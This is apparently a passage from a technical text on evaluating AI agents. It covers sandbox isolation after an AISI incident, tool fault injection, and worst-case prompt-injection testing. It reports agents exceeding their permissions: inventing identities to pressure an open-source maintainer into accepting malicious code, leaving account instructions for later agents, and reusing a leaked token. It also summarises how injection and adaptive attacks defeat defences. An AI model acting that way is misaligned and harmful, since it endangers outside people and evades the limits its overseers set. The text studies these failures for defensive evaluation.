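In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do at their best.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

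So AISI's statement about the network was true, but AISI wrongly assumed that the agents would use the connection for little besides downloading tools. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several off-limits systems, but gave no explicit rules for using the internet.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes sandbox failures from permission failures. A sandbox fails when an agent gets past the technical boundary, while permissions fail when it does something unauthorised inside a boundary that holds. AISI's sandbox kept the agents out of its other systems, but they attempted harm through a connection they were allowed to use. In Irregular's environment, the boundary that everyone relied on was missing. Testing the connection would have exposed Irregular's error, but AISI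 would have learned nothing new from it.

AISI's open connection also linked runs that should have been separate. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The first agent's breach of containment therefore broke the answers assumption for later agents. An evaluator who treats such runs as independent trials, as pass^k requires, would get the agent's reliability wrong.

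AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it will grant internet access only when there is a specific reason to. It will also check that the intended route to a solution works. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic's own pre-release tests now include a challenge that has no permitted solution.

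### Checking isolation

An evaluator can check whether the agent's machine is online before any agent uses it. A script on the machine tries to contact an outside server that the evaluator owns and that logs every visit. If the script's visit appears in the log, the machine is online.

This is much more efficient than watching for bad behaviour. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. At exactly that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a probability of only

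$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

of producing even one. A single request to a test address could have revealed the open connection in seconds.

If no visit appears, the evaluator knows only that the routes the script tried were closed at that moment. The airline's `search_policy` tool may run on a different server with its own connection, and a technician may change a network setting the next morning. It makes sense to repeat the check through every tool and again during the run.

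Tools can also reach outside the test through credentials, so the evaluator lists every key, password and card number stored in the tools or the environment, along with what each one permits. For the airline, the list should show whether `refund` uses the payment provider's test key or the live one. This check would catch the real $60 payment, which could happen even if the agent's own machine were offline. But the list can't include credentials that an agent acquires during a run. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered new accounts with outside services.

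Outbound-traffic logs record which machine contacted which address during the run and how much data it sent. If the test should be offline, any outside connection signals a problem. Once the internet is allowed, someone has to judge what each connection was for. An agent downloading a tool from GitHub and an agent contacting a maintainer there may produce similar entries, and encryption hides the content. Irregular points out that logs of hacking tests are full of attacks because attacking is the task, so ordinary monitoring software also flags legitimate actions. The logs don't show what a tool does from someone else's server, and they can't help anyone intervene during the run if nobody reads them until three months later.

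Test designers also need to check that invented targets aren't real. Internet standards reserve name endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register as public domains. If a fictional company's domain has one of these endings, it can't belong to a real company, but the ending is also a strong hint to the agent that it is in a test.

### Isolation and realism

That hint is a small example of a broader objection, that strict isolation makes a test less like deployment. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with the model. CAISI found legitimate uses of internet access in its own logs, such as installing software and reading documentation, and accepts that measuring the most a model can do requires full access on some tasks. A safety test that cuts off these resources may understate a dangerous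 capability, which is a serious error.

The objection is strong for tests of attack capability and weak for most others. An airline's refund agent doesn't need the open web, so a test that confines it to four tools and a test database is closer to its deployment than one with a browser. An evaluator can also choose a middle ground between full web access and none, by allowing only approved domains or putting a snapshot of the relevant pages inside the test. Both options still limit what the agent can reach, because the evaluator has to guess which pages a resourceful agent would want.

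A test with live access can still be unrealistic in other ways. AISI had switched off filters that the public versions of the models have. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary result from a test that OpenAI developed after its July incident. The test measures how often models compromise systems outside their task. With the harness and system prompt of a released product, the rate could be more than 100 times lower than in OpenAI's research setup. The figure comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation, but it suggests that tests using a harness built to measure maximum capability poorly predict how often the deployed agent would misbehave.

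Realism also makes a mistake about isolation more serious. Anthropic notes that cyber tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not by itself clear evidence that an agent has left the simulation. As the imitation improves, the agent is less able to tell a real company from an invented one, and the safety of the test depends more on the network settings.

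## Tools that fail at a stated rate

Testing an agent only with tools inside the test environment can give a poor forecast of deployment, because test tools rarely break. The airline's `refund` works every time on a local database, but the live payment service will sometimes time out. Fault injection means deliberately making a tool fail or return wrong data to see how the agent responds. In terms of the contract, the evaluator breaks the assumption $A$ and measures $r$, the agent's success rate when $A$ fails.

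"The tools failed 10% of the time" is too vague to describe such a test. A fault model has to answer five questions:

| Question | A possible answer for the airline |
|---|---|
| Which faults occur? | `refund` returns a timeout error |
| At which calls? | Any call to `refund`, none to the other three tools |
| How often? | Each call has a 10% chance, independently of the others |
| For how long? | One call, after which the tool works again |
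| Can the agent recover? | Yes, because the failed call moved no money and a second try works |

The last answer is easy to get wrong because a payment can go through just before the timeout, and retrying then repeats the payment.

Faults also differ in whether the agent gets any warning. An announced fault comes with an error message, such as a timeout or the code 429, which web services return when they receive too many requests. A silent fault looks like a normal reply but has the wrong content, such as an outdated fare, a list with one flight missing, or a refund rule that the airline has withdrawn. The agent has to notice a silent fault before it can react sensibly.

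### Rates per call and rates per task

If each call fails independently with probability $f$, the chance of at least one fault in a task with $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $n = 8$, this comes to 57%. An evaluator who wants faults in only 10% of eight-call tasks must set the per-call rate to about 1.3%.

Whether faults are independent matters as much as how often they occur, because two tests with the same fault rate per call can expose an agent to frequent minor problems or rare severe ones. Suppose the airline's connection to all its systems goes down in one conversation out of ten and stays down until that conversation ends. If conversations have the same number of calls, 10% of calls still fail, but only 10% of conversations are affected, compared with 57% when faults are independent. An immediate retry works nine times out of ten when faults are independent, but never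 during the outage.

As with simulated tools, a fixed fault rate per call exposes careful agents to more faults because they make more calls. An evaluator can avoid this by placing exactly one fault in every run.

### The injector in ReliabilityBench

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, defines a fault as $F = (p, \mathit{effect}, \mathit{recovery})$: the probability of injecting it, what it does to the tool's response, and whether a retry can succeed. A setting called $\lambda$ selects a profile of faults. When the agent calls a tool, the injector follows these steps:

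1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. It uses the number to select a fault from the profile, or none.
3. If it selects none, it runs the tool and returns the real response.
4. If the fault is recoverable, it returns an error message without running the tool.
5. If the fault is not recoverable, it runs the tool and returns an altered response.

The profile for $\lambda = 0.2$ actually makes 17.5% of calls fail. Timeouts and temporary rate limits each account for a quarter of the faults, partial responses for 20%, and changed data formats and stale data for 15% each. At that rate, a task with two calls has a 32% chance of at least one fault, and a task with five calls has a 62% chance. Without faults, Gupta's scheduling tasks averaged 2.1 calls and the travel tasks 5.4, so the same $\lambda$ is much harsher for the travel tasks.

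Step 4 optimistically assumes that a call has no effect whenever the injector makes it time out. An agent that repeats every timed-out `refund` would do well in this test but could pay customers twice on a real service. The injector also draws separately for each call, so it doesn't simulate lasting outages.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, with 80 episodes per condition. When only one type of fault was active at a time, agents succeeded in 79 episodes (98.75%) with timeouts and 75 (93.75%) with rate limits. With a mix of faults, they succeeded in 77. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but a difference of a few episodes is weak support for that ranking.

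The study also compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent criticises its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). The extra step may have hindered recovery, though a difference this size could be due to chance.

### How many faults reach the agent

A much larger study seems to show that infrastructure faults are hardly a problem any more. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require tools such as a web browser, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They ran each task five times and set the fault rate to 20% per call, with this mix:

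| Fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Rate limit | 20% |
| Network error | 15% |
| Partial response | 5% |
| Malformed response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

Nine in ten of these faults are announced. The researchers measured fault robustness as

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the success rate with working tools and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ the rate with faults. An agent that drops from 60% to 57% scores 0.95. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA, and they lost more when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle real technical failures gracefully, but they caution that their faults cover only part of what agents meet in deployment.

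Their pseudocode suggests another reason for the high scores. When a fault strikes, the wrapper around the tool makes up to three recovery attempts of its own, which succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only if all three fail, so the share of calls in which it sees one is

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021.$$

In the text beside the pseudocode, the agent does the retrying, which would make the test much harder. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the agent had a 16% chance of seeing any fault in an eight-call task, compared with 83% at the nominal rate. Even an agent that failed every task in which it saw a fault would then keep about 84% of its score. Silent faults (partial, malformed and empty responses) make up a tenth of the fault mix, so the agent would have received one in about 500 calls.

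Deployed systems often retry failed calls automatically too, so a wrapper like this is realistic. But a near-perfect score then reflects both the agent and the wrapper, so an airline whose own software doesn't retry can't assume that the same agent will do as well with that software.

### Whether agents notice

An agent can fail a task because it missed a fault, or because it noticed the fault but found no way around it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured noticing and recovery separately, using 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It tested six models in three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an ordinary model from the same family.

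Each run with a fault had only one. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a corrupted value in the correct format. To corrupt a value, the injector changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. It left the underlying records intact.

The researcher ran 1,920 trials but analysed only 1,694, because the fault never fired in the other 226. An agent can't discover that a tool is missing if it never calls it. The missing-tool fault fired in 71% of its trials and the renamed-parameter fault in 74%, while timeouts and corrupted values fired in nearly all of theirs. Excluding trials where the fault never fired makes sense, but it means the results for missing tools and renamed parameters come from a selected sample, the runs in which the agent chose to use the affected tool.

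| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |

Agents noticed the three announced faults about equally often, although each calls for a different response, but they were 32 points worse at noticing corrupted values. The 26.8% in the top row comes from runs in which the call succeeded but the agent still reported a problem, so some of the 58.8% is probably general suspicion rather than detection. A language model made these judgements from the agent's text and agreed with a human coder on 86% of 92 trials, which is reliable enough for a gap this wide.

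The top row is even more important for interpreting the last column. Two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the models' choices vary. Without that baseline, an evaluator might think that timeouts ruin 40% of runs, but the difference from clean runs is under four points, which is within ordinary variation. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. It is unclear how long that fault lasted, because Kraishan writes both that calls after the fault behave normally and that no retry can undo the loss of a tool.

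The recovery rate for corrupted values is inflated because the comparison covers only the state of the environment and misses wrong values that the agent just passes on. If `read_reservation` returns the wrong departure time and the agent repeats it to the customer, she could miss her flight, but the run still counts as a recovery because the airline's database is correct.

Reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often and recovered about equally often. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, so these results may not hold for reasoning models in general. Adding an instruction to check the result of every call didn't improve detection in the one pair that received it.

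### What a retry can fix

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar gap with a different design. Their program records a clean run, then repeats it with one tool response changed. They wrote or adapted 10 scenarios for each of 12 fault types. Four types are execution faults, such as timeouts and permission errors, four are silent data faults (stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results), and four are deliberate attacks.

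Five agent configurations together passed 184 of 200 runs with execution faults (92%) and 95 of 200 with data faults (47.5%). The best agent passed 105 of the 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. To pass, an agent usually has to respond honestly but doesn't have to finish the task. After a timeout, for example, it passes if it acknowledges the problem and doesn't invent a result.

In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, along with the year. Three of the five configurations presented that figure as current. The other two gave the 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

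Mazumder and Lia then tried simple fixes on the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B. Automatic retries raised its passes for timeouts from 3 out of 10 to all 10, but its passes for stale data went from 4 to 3. The lack of improvement on stale data is expected, because only an error triggers a retry and a stale reply contains none.

Retries also raised the passes for permission errors from 3 to 10, but this gain is harder to believe. It depends on the assumption that a fault lasts for only one call, which let the second attempt go through. A real system that denies the agent permission to issue refunds will deny it again a second later, and the gain would disappear. The smaller changes in these results are mostly noise. Without any fix, the same agent passed 5 permission scenarios in the main comparison and 3 in the later baseline.

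### When the agent is to blame

It seems unfair to fault an agent for believing a tool it had no reason to doubt. A fairer rule would blame the agent for trusting a false result only if it could see contrary evidence before acting.

Timing decides such cases. Let $T_E$ be the step at which evidence against the false result first appears in what the agent can read, and $T_S$ the step at which the agent acts on that result. The agent is to blame only if

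$$T_E < T_S.$$

If the evidence never appears, $T_E$ is infinite and the condition fails.

Suppose `read_reservation` wrongly returns a fare of $300 for the ticket that cost $240. The agent subtracts the new fare of $180 and refunds $120, twice what the airline owes. The verdict depends on the rest of the transcript:

- The customer wrote in her first message that she had paid $240. The contradiction was visible before the refund, so the agent should have caught it.
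- The reply from `refund` mentions an original payment of $240. The evidence came too late to prevent the payment, though the agent can still be blamed if it reads that line and tells the customer that everything is in order.
- No message or reply mentions another fare. The airline has lost $60 because of its booking system.

A plain success rate counts all three as the same failure. The detection rate for corrupted values in Kraishan's study also mixes such cases. An agent can notice a fuel level above the tank's capacity, but it may have no way to notice a share price that is 20% too high. Some of the 41% of corrupted values that agents missed may therefore have been impossible to catch from the transcript. The census scenario is clearer because the reply included the year, so $T_E$ came before any answer.

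An agent can escape blame under this rule by checking less, because it is judged only on the evidence it has seen. If one more call would have revealed the true fare, an agent that never makes the call is not blamed, while one that makes it and overlooks the contradiction is. An evaluator who wants careful agents could add a requirement to the contract, such as reading the payment record before any refund above $100. Skipping that check would then count as a separate failure, whatever the record contains.

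### Faults that last

The studies so far mostly used faults that affect one call. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested faults that persist, and its agents did far worse. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The paper distinguishes permanent faults, which recur until someone repairs the tool, from transient faults, which clear up on their own, and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts.

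To get a realistic mix of faults, they collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP software projects and had a language model classify the failures reported in them. In the resulting profile, 91.3% of faults are permanent. Explicit errors, whether permanent or not, make up 71.2% of faults, wrong or malformed content makes up 19.1%, and delays and missing replies make up the rest.

The experiment used 25 tasks and two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each combination was run three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. With faults, the average task-completion score given by a judge model fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a real advantage for either. In the runs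 with faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of the time and the smaller one 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper concludes in its title that "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", which is less surprising given how the faults were injected. The injector drew a fault at a run's first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool, so most of the agents never had a properly working tool. A more capable model can't look up live data through tools that return only errors, so the test left little room for capability to help. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were temporary (transient or intermittent).

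The scoring made matters worse. In one run, the agent said that it couldn't reach the map service and offered to try another approach, and it scored 0 on every measure. In another, the agent did unit conversions from memory instead of calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. If an airline's payment service is down all day, the agent should say so. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also report a stricter measure that gives no credit for answers without proper tool use.

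Some evidence suggests that the framework matters. Agents in LangChain, a popular framework, lost about 0.9 points less than agents in the framework that came with the benchmark. The statistical support is borderline, and agents in the benchmark's framework also made more tool calls, so they encountered more faults.

### Do capable agents already cope?

The Princeton study and the MCP study appear to contradict each other mostly because they use different fault models. One reports scores near the maximum, and the other reports a 60% drop.

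| Study | How long a fault lasts | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | One call | 94% to 99% success, depending on the fault |
| Rabanser and colleagues | One call, possibly hidden by automatic retries | Most models keep nearly all of their success rate |
| Kraishan | One call, unclear for a missing tool | Only a missing tool clearly reduces recovery |
| Mazumder and Lia | One call | 92% pass with execution faults, 47.5% with data faults |
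| Iannillo and colleagues | Usually the whole run, on every tool | Average score falls from 8.08 to 3.23 |

Agents, including fairly old models, usually cope with faults that are reported and temporary, since a second attempt is often enough. Neither of the two models coped when every tool stayed broken, and it is hard to see how any model could have done the tasks. Both conditions are poor tests for an effect of capability, because the first is too easy and the second is close to impossible.

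The informative cases lie in between, where agents differ more, such as a broken tool with a workaround or a wrong value that conflicts with something the agent has already read. In AgentCheck, the configurations passed between 13 and 29 of the 40 scenarios with silent data faults. The strongest agent overall also did best on these, which suggests that capability helps. Kraishan's results suggest the opposite, because the reasoning models detected problems less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. But the two studies compare different things, since a reasoning model isn't simply a more capable version of its counterpart.

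Both studies, using different tasks, models and scoring, found that agents handle announced faults much better than silent ones. "Capable agents already cope with infrastructure faults" is therefore a fair claim only about brief, announced faults. This assessment may become outdated, since the newest model in the Princeton comparison came out in May 2026 and later models may be better at noticing bad data.

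### Injected rates and real rates

None of the five studies measured how often tools fail in production. The researchers chose the 20% and 17.5% rates. Gupta nevertheless advises readers to expect 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. That discount would be right only for a company whose tools and users behave as they do in the test.

The MCP study has the best evidence on which faults occur, but its data come from problems people reported. Iannillo and colleagues say their profile reflects the mix of reported failures, "not operational failure rates". They also call it a stress profile, because public reports over-represent lasting, reproducible failures. Few people would report a timeout that disappeared on the second try, so permanent faults probably make up much less than 91.3% of the faults agents encounter.

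Even a 20% fault rate is low compared with that of ToolBench's real APIs, where Guo and colleagues measured a 44.4% success rate. But an airline's payment provider, with a service contract and engineers on call, should fail far less often than a large collection of public APIs.

An evaluator who wants to stress an agent has good reason to inject faults more often than they occur in production. At a realistic rate of, say, 0.3% per call, the evaluator would need hundreds of calls to see a single fault. But this doesn't justify quoting the success rate measured under the higher fault rate as a forecast.

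The airline can get a forecast by measuring its tools and its agent separately. Its logs already contain the announced faults. Suppose 120 of last month's 40,000 calls to `refund` timed out, a rate of 0.3%. If 100 of those timeouts fell within one 20-minute outage, the airline should also test the agent with `refund` down for a whole conversation.

Silent faults don't appear in error logs, so someone has to compare the tool's replies with another record, such as the bank's. If a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen replies and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at 1% the chance of finding none would be only $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$. Even at 1% per call, though, about 8% of eight-call conversations would contain a false reply.

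The agent's success rate under each kind of fault then comes from injection. Let $p_a$ and $p_s$ be the shares of conversations with an announced and a silent fault, and $r_a$ and $r_s$ the agent's success rates in them. If no conversation has both kinds,

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = (1 - p_a - p_s)\,q + p_a r_a + p_s r_s.$$

Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of conversations with working tools, 85% with an announced fault and 30% with a silent one. If 4% of conversations have an announced fault and 1% a silent one, overall success is 89.2%. If the clerk later finds that silent faults affect 5% of conversations, the airline can lower the forecast to 86.8% without running the agent again.

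This works only if the injected faults resemble the real ones in number and duration. At a fault rate of 20% per call, about half of eight-call runs contain two or more faults, which would be rare on a dependable service outside an outage. One fault per run, as in Kraishan's study, better matches isolated errors. To simulate an outage, the airline could copy the timing of a real one from its logs and make the replica of `refund` fail in the same pattern.

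## Worst-case and best-case tool behaviour

A fault rate describes unintended failures. An attacker who wants the airline's money won't cause failures at a fixed rate. If a passage planted in the policy collection makes the agent issue refunds, the attacker will plant it wherever possible, so last month's logs are a poor guide to how often the agent will encounter it next month. Evaluators can instead assume the worst case, in which a tool behaves in the most damaging way within a stated set of behaviours.

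### The mean and the minimum

Call the set of behaviours $B$, and let $s(b)$ be the agent's success rate when the tools behave in way $b$. The worst-case score is

$$s_{\min} = \min_{b \in B} s(b),$$

while an average gives each behaviour a weight $w_b$ for how often it occurs:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{b \in B} w_b\, s(b).$$

Suppose the airline compares two refund agents under three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
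|---|---|---|---|
| All tools work as documented | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| `search_policy` returns an outdated rule | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| `search_policy` returns a passage with hostile instructions | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Agent A's mean is $0.90 \times 0.90 + 0.09 \times 0.70 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.874$, and its minimum is 0.10. Agent B has a mean of 0.789 and a minimum of 0.60. A's performance on hostile passages barely affects its mean, which would be 0.873 even if A failed on all of them.

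The mean is a good forecast as long as the weights stay accurate, but an attacker can change them. If hostile passages appear in 20% of conversations and the other two behaviours become proportionally less common, A's mean falls to 0.73 and B's to 0.75. The minimum depends on which behaviours the airline includes in $B$ but not on their weights, so the airline can use it without knowing how often attacks will happen.

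### Limits on the set

With no limits on $B$, the worst-case score is useless. `refund` could report success without paying, and every tool the agent might use to check could confirm the payment. The agent would then read the same text as in a world where the customer has her money. If the agent tells her with probability $x$ that she has been paid, it is right with probability $x$ in the world where she has been paid and $1-x$ in the other, and the smaller of these is at most 0.5. If the task is to get her the money, every agent's worst-case score is 0.

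A useful $B$ answers at least five questions. For the airline, the answers might be:

- Which tools are hostile? `search_policy` may return planted text, but `refund` and the booking records are trustworthy.
- What can the attacker change? One passage in the policy collection, and no fares or payment records.
- What does the attacker know? The airline's public rules, but not the agent's instructions or the customer's request.
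- Does the attacker adapt to the agent? Yes, by watching which passages lead to a refund.
- How many attempts does the attacker get? Twenty-five, before the airline's staff notice.

The first answer is easy to get wrong because `read_reservation` can also carry hostile text if booking records have a notes field that customers fill in. In AgentCanary, Li and colleagues give a separate threat model for each entry point, including web pages and emails that the agent reads, compromised third-party tools, and memory that already contains false facts. They don't claim that every combination of entry point and harm is equally common or feasible. $B$ would also need to include a tool that its maker alters after the airline has approved it.

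For accidents, evaluators can limit $B$ to failures that have happened. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ties each of its 22 disturbances to a verified bug report or a published study. Misleading information about tools, such as false claims about speed or cost, cut accuracy by roughly 40%, temporary errors by about 30%, and typos and reworded text by less than 5%. Such a set contains only realistic failures, but it omits the unreported ones that an attacker would look for.

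### AgentDojo

A planted instruction of this kind is usually called a prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that much of the later work extends. The test has 97 user tasks in four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment also has attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger's account. Pairing these goals with the user tasks gives 629 security cases.

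A case runs in four steps:

1. The program sets up the records that the tools will read and inserts the attacker's text at marked places, such as the body of an email.
2. The agent starts on the user's task and meets that text in a tool's reply.
3. The agent carries on until it finishes.
4. Ordinary code inspects the final state to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

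Debenedetti and colleagues programmed their tools instead of simulating them with a language model, as ToolEmu does, because an injected instruction might fool the simulator as well as the agent. For the same reason, they didn't want a language model as the judge.

One assumption about the attacker can substantially change an evaluation's results. In one evaluation of GPT-4o, the standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it correctly named the user and the model, 45.8% when it named neither, and only about 23% when it used a wrong name. An evaluator who assumed that the attacker would get a name wrong would have measured about half the risk.

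Debenedetti and colleagues also count a collection of attacks as successful on a case if any attack in it works. This is a minimum over a finite $B$, which they take separately for each case. Let $s_i(b)$ be the chance that the agent resists attack $b$ on case $i$. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{b \in B} s_i(b) \;\le\; \min_{b \in B} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(b).$$

The left side describes an attacker who can pick the best attack for each case, and the right side describes one who must use the same attack in every case. If two attacks each beat the agent on a different half of the cases, the agent scores 0 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The right side better fits someone who plants a passage in the airline's policy collection, because they can't know which customer will trigger it. A customer who attacks through her own booking fits the left side, since she can tailor the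 text to the request.

### Why a passed test proves little

No evaluator can try every text that an attacker might write. The tested attacks form a subset $B'$ of $B$, and a minimum over fewer behaviours can't be lower:

$$\min_{b \in B} s(b) \;\le\; \min_{b \in B'} s(b).$$

Testing an agent against a finite set of attacks gives only an upper bound on its worst-case score. An agent that resists all 50 tested attacks may still fail against an untested one.

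The bound holds for true success rates, but measured rates are noisy, and picking the lowest of many exaggerates the damage. If an agent's true success rate is 90% under each of 100 attacks, and the evaluator runs each attack 20 times, the chance that at least one attack appears to cut success to 70% or lower is about two in three. Running the apparently worst attack again on fresh tasks removes this exaggeration. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes such a design, in which testers developed attacks on some user tasks and measured them on others.

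A lower bound has to come from an argument about how the system works. One defence in AgentDojo has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text. An agent that only summarises emails then has no tool for sending money, whatever the emails contain. The defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of the cases the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The airline's agent would be such a case, since it needs `refund` to handle refunds.

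### Attackers that adapt

A fixed list of attacks soon becomes a poor $B'$, because developers can build a defence that recognises the list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attackers that revised their attempts after seeing the results. Attack success against most of the defences was originally reported as close to zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One model, trained to resist injections, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. In a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

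Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. A company may reasonably object that few fraudsters have such resources. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) answers part of this objection by using a much weaker attacker. This attacker doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user will ask, learns only how often an attempt succeeds, and gets six rounds of revision per target.

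Even this attacker did well against several defences. PIGuard, a filter that screens tool outputs for injected instructions, stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks got through on that model and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues got 71% of attacks past the same filter with an attacker that could see its confidence score. The underlying models and search methods differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback, but PIGuard's 100% block rate clearly applies to only one $B'$.

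Adapted attacks aren't always stronger than standard ones. AutoDojo's did worse against some weak defences, partly because the program had to return a text different from the ones it started with. An evaluator should therefore run both kinds of attack and keep the agent's lower score.

The wording of the user's task also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and its details, and in 54.2% when the user let the content the agent read determine the action. The airline's agent resembles the second case more than it appears to, because it consults `search_policy` to find out what it may do.

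Repeated attempts can also raise the risk. When CAISI repeated five attacks on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate was lower, probably because some attacks nearly always failed while others soon succeeded, a difference hidden by the average. The attacks' tasks also differed greatly in severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. In a separate comparison, attacks that CAISI built with the UK's AI Security Institute for this model succeeded 81% of the time, against 11% for the best existing attack.

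Newer models resist prompt injection better, but not completely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also did not mention it in its final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are averages over whatever the participants tried, and they understate the worst case, since at least one attack succeeded against every model. Successes also kept accumulating steadily, with no sign that the participants were running out of attacks.

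The three tests make quite different assumptions:

| | AgentDojo's standard attack | AutoDojo | Public competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes | Text at marked places in tool outputs | Text at marked places in tool outputs | A fixed part of one data source |
| Attacker knows | Names of the user and the model | General types of defence | The conversation so far and the exact action to trigger |
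| Attacker adapts | No | Yes, from the number of successes | Yes, from the agent's responses |
| Attempts | One per case | Six rounds per target | No fixed budget reported |

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less than the participants did. That reasoning is fair about knowledge, but the participants didn't try every possible text, so a better attack on the same scenario could still exist.

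CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weaker models seldom worked on robust ones. An evaluator with a limited budget therefore gets more from attacks that have beaten a robust model. The supply of attacks also needs renewing. The competition's organiser, Gray Swan, has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

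### Which direction is cautious

When claiming that an agent is safe to deploy, it is cautious to assume that its tools behave badly, but when claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it is cautious to assume that they work well. Suppose a model breaks into 5% of the target machines in a hacking test, but its command shell keeps crashing. With a working shell, it might break into 40%, so the crashes can make a dangerous model look harmless. If an airline were testing whether an agent was safe to deploy, such crashes would make the test harsher.

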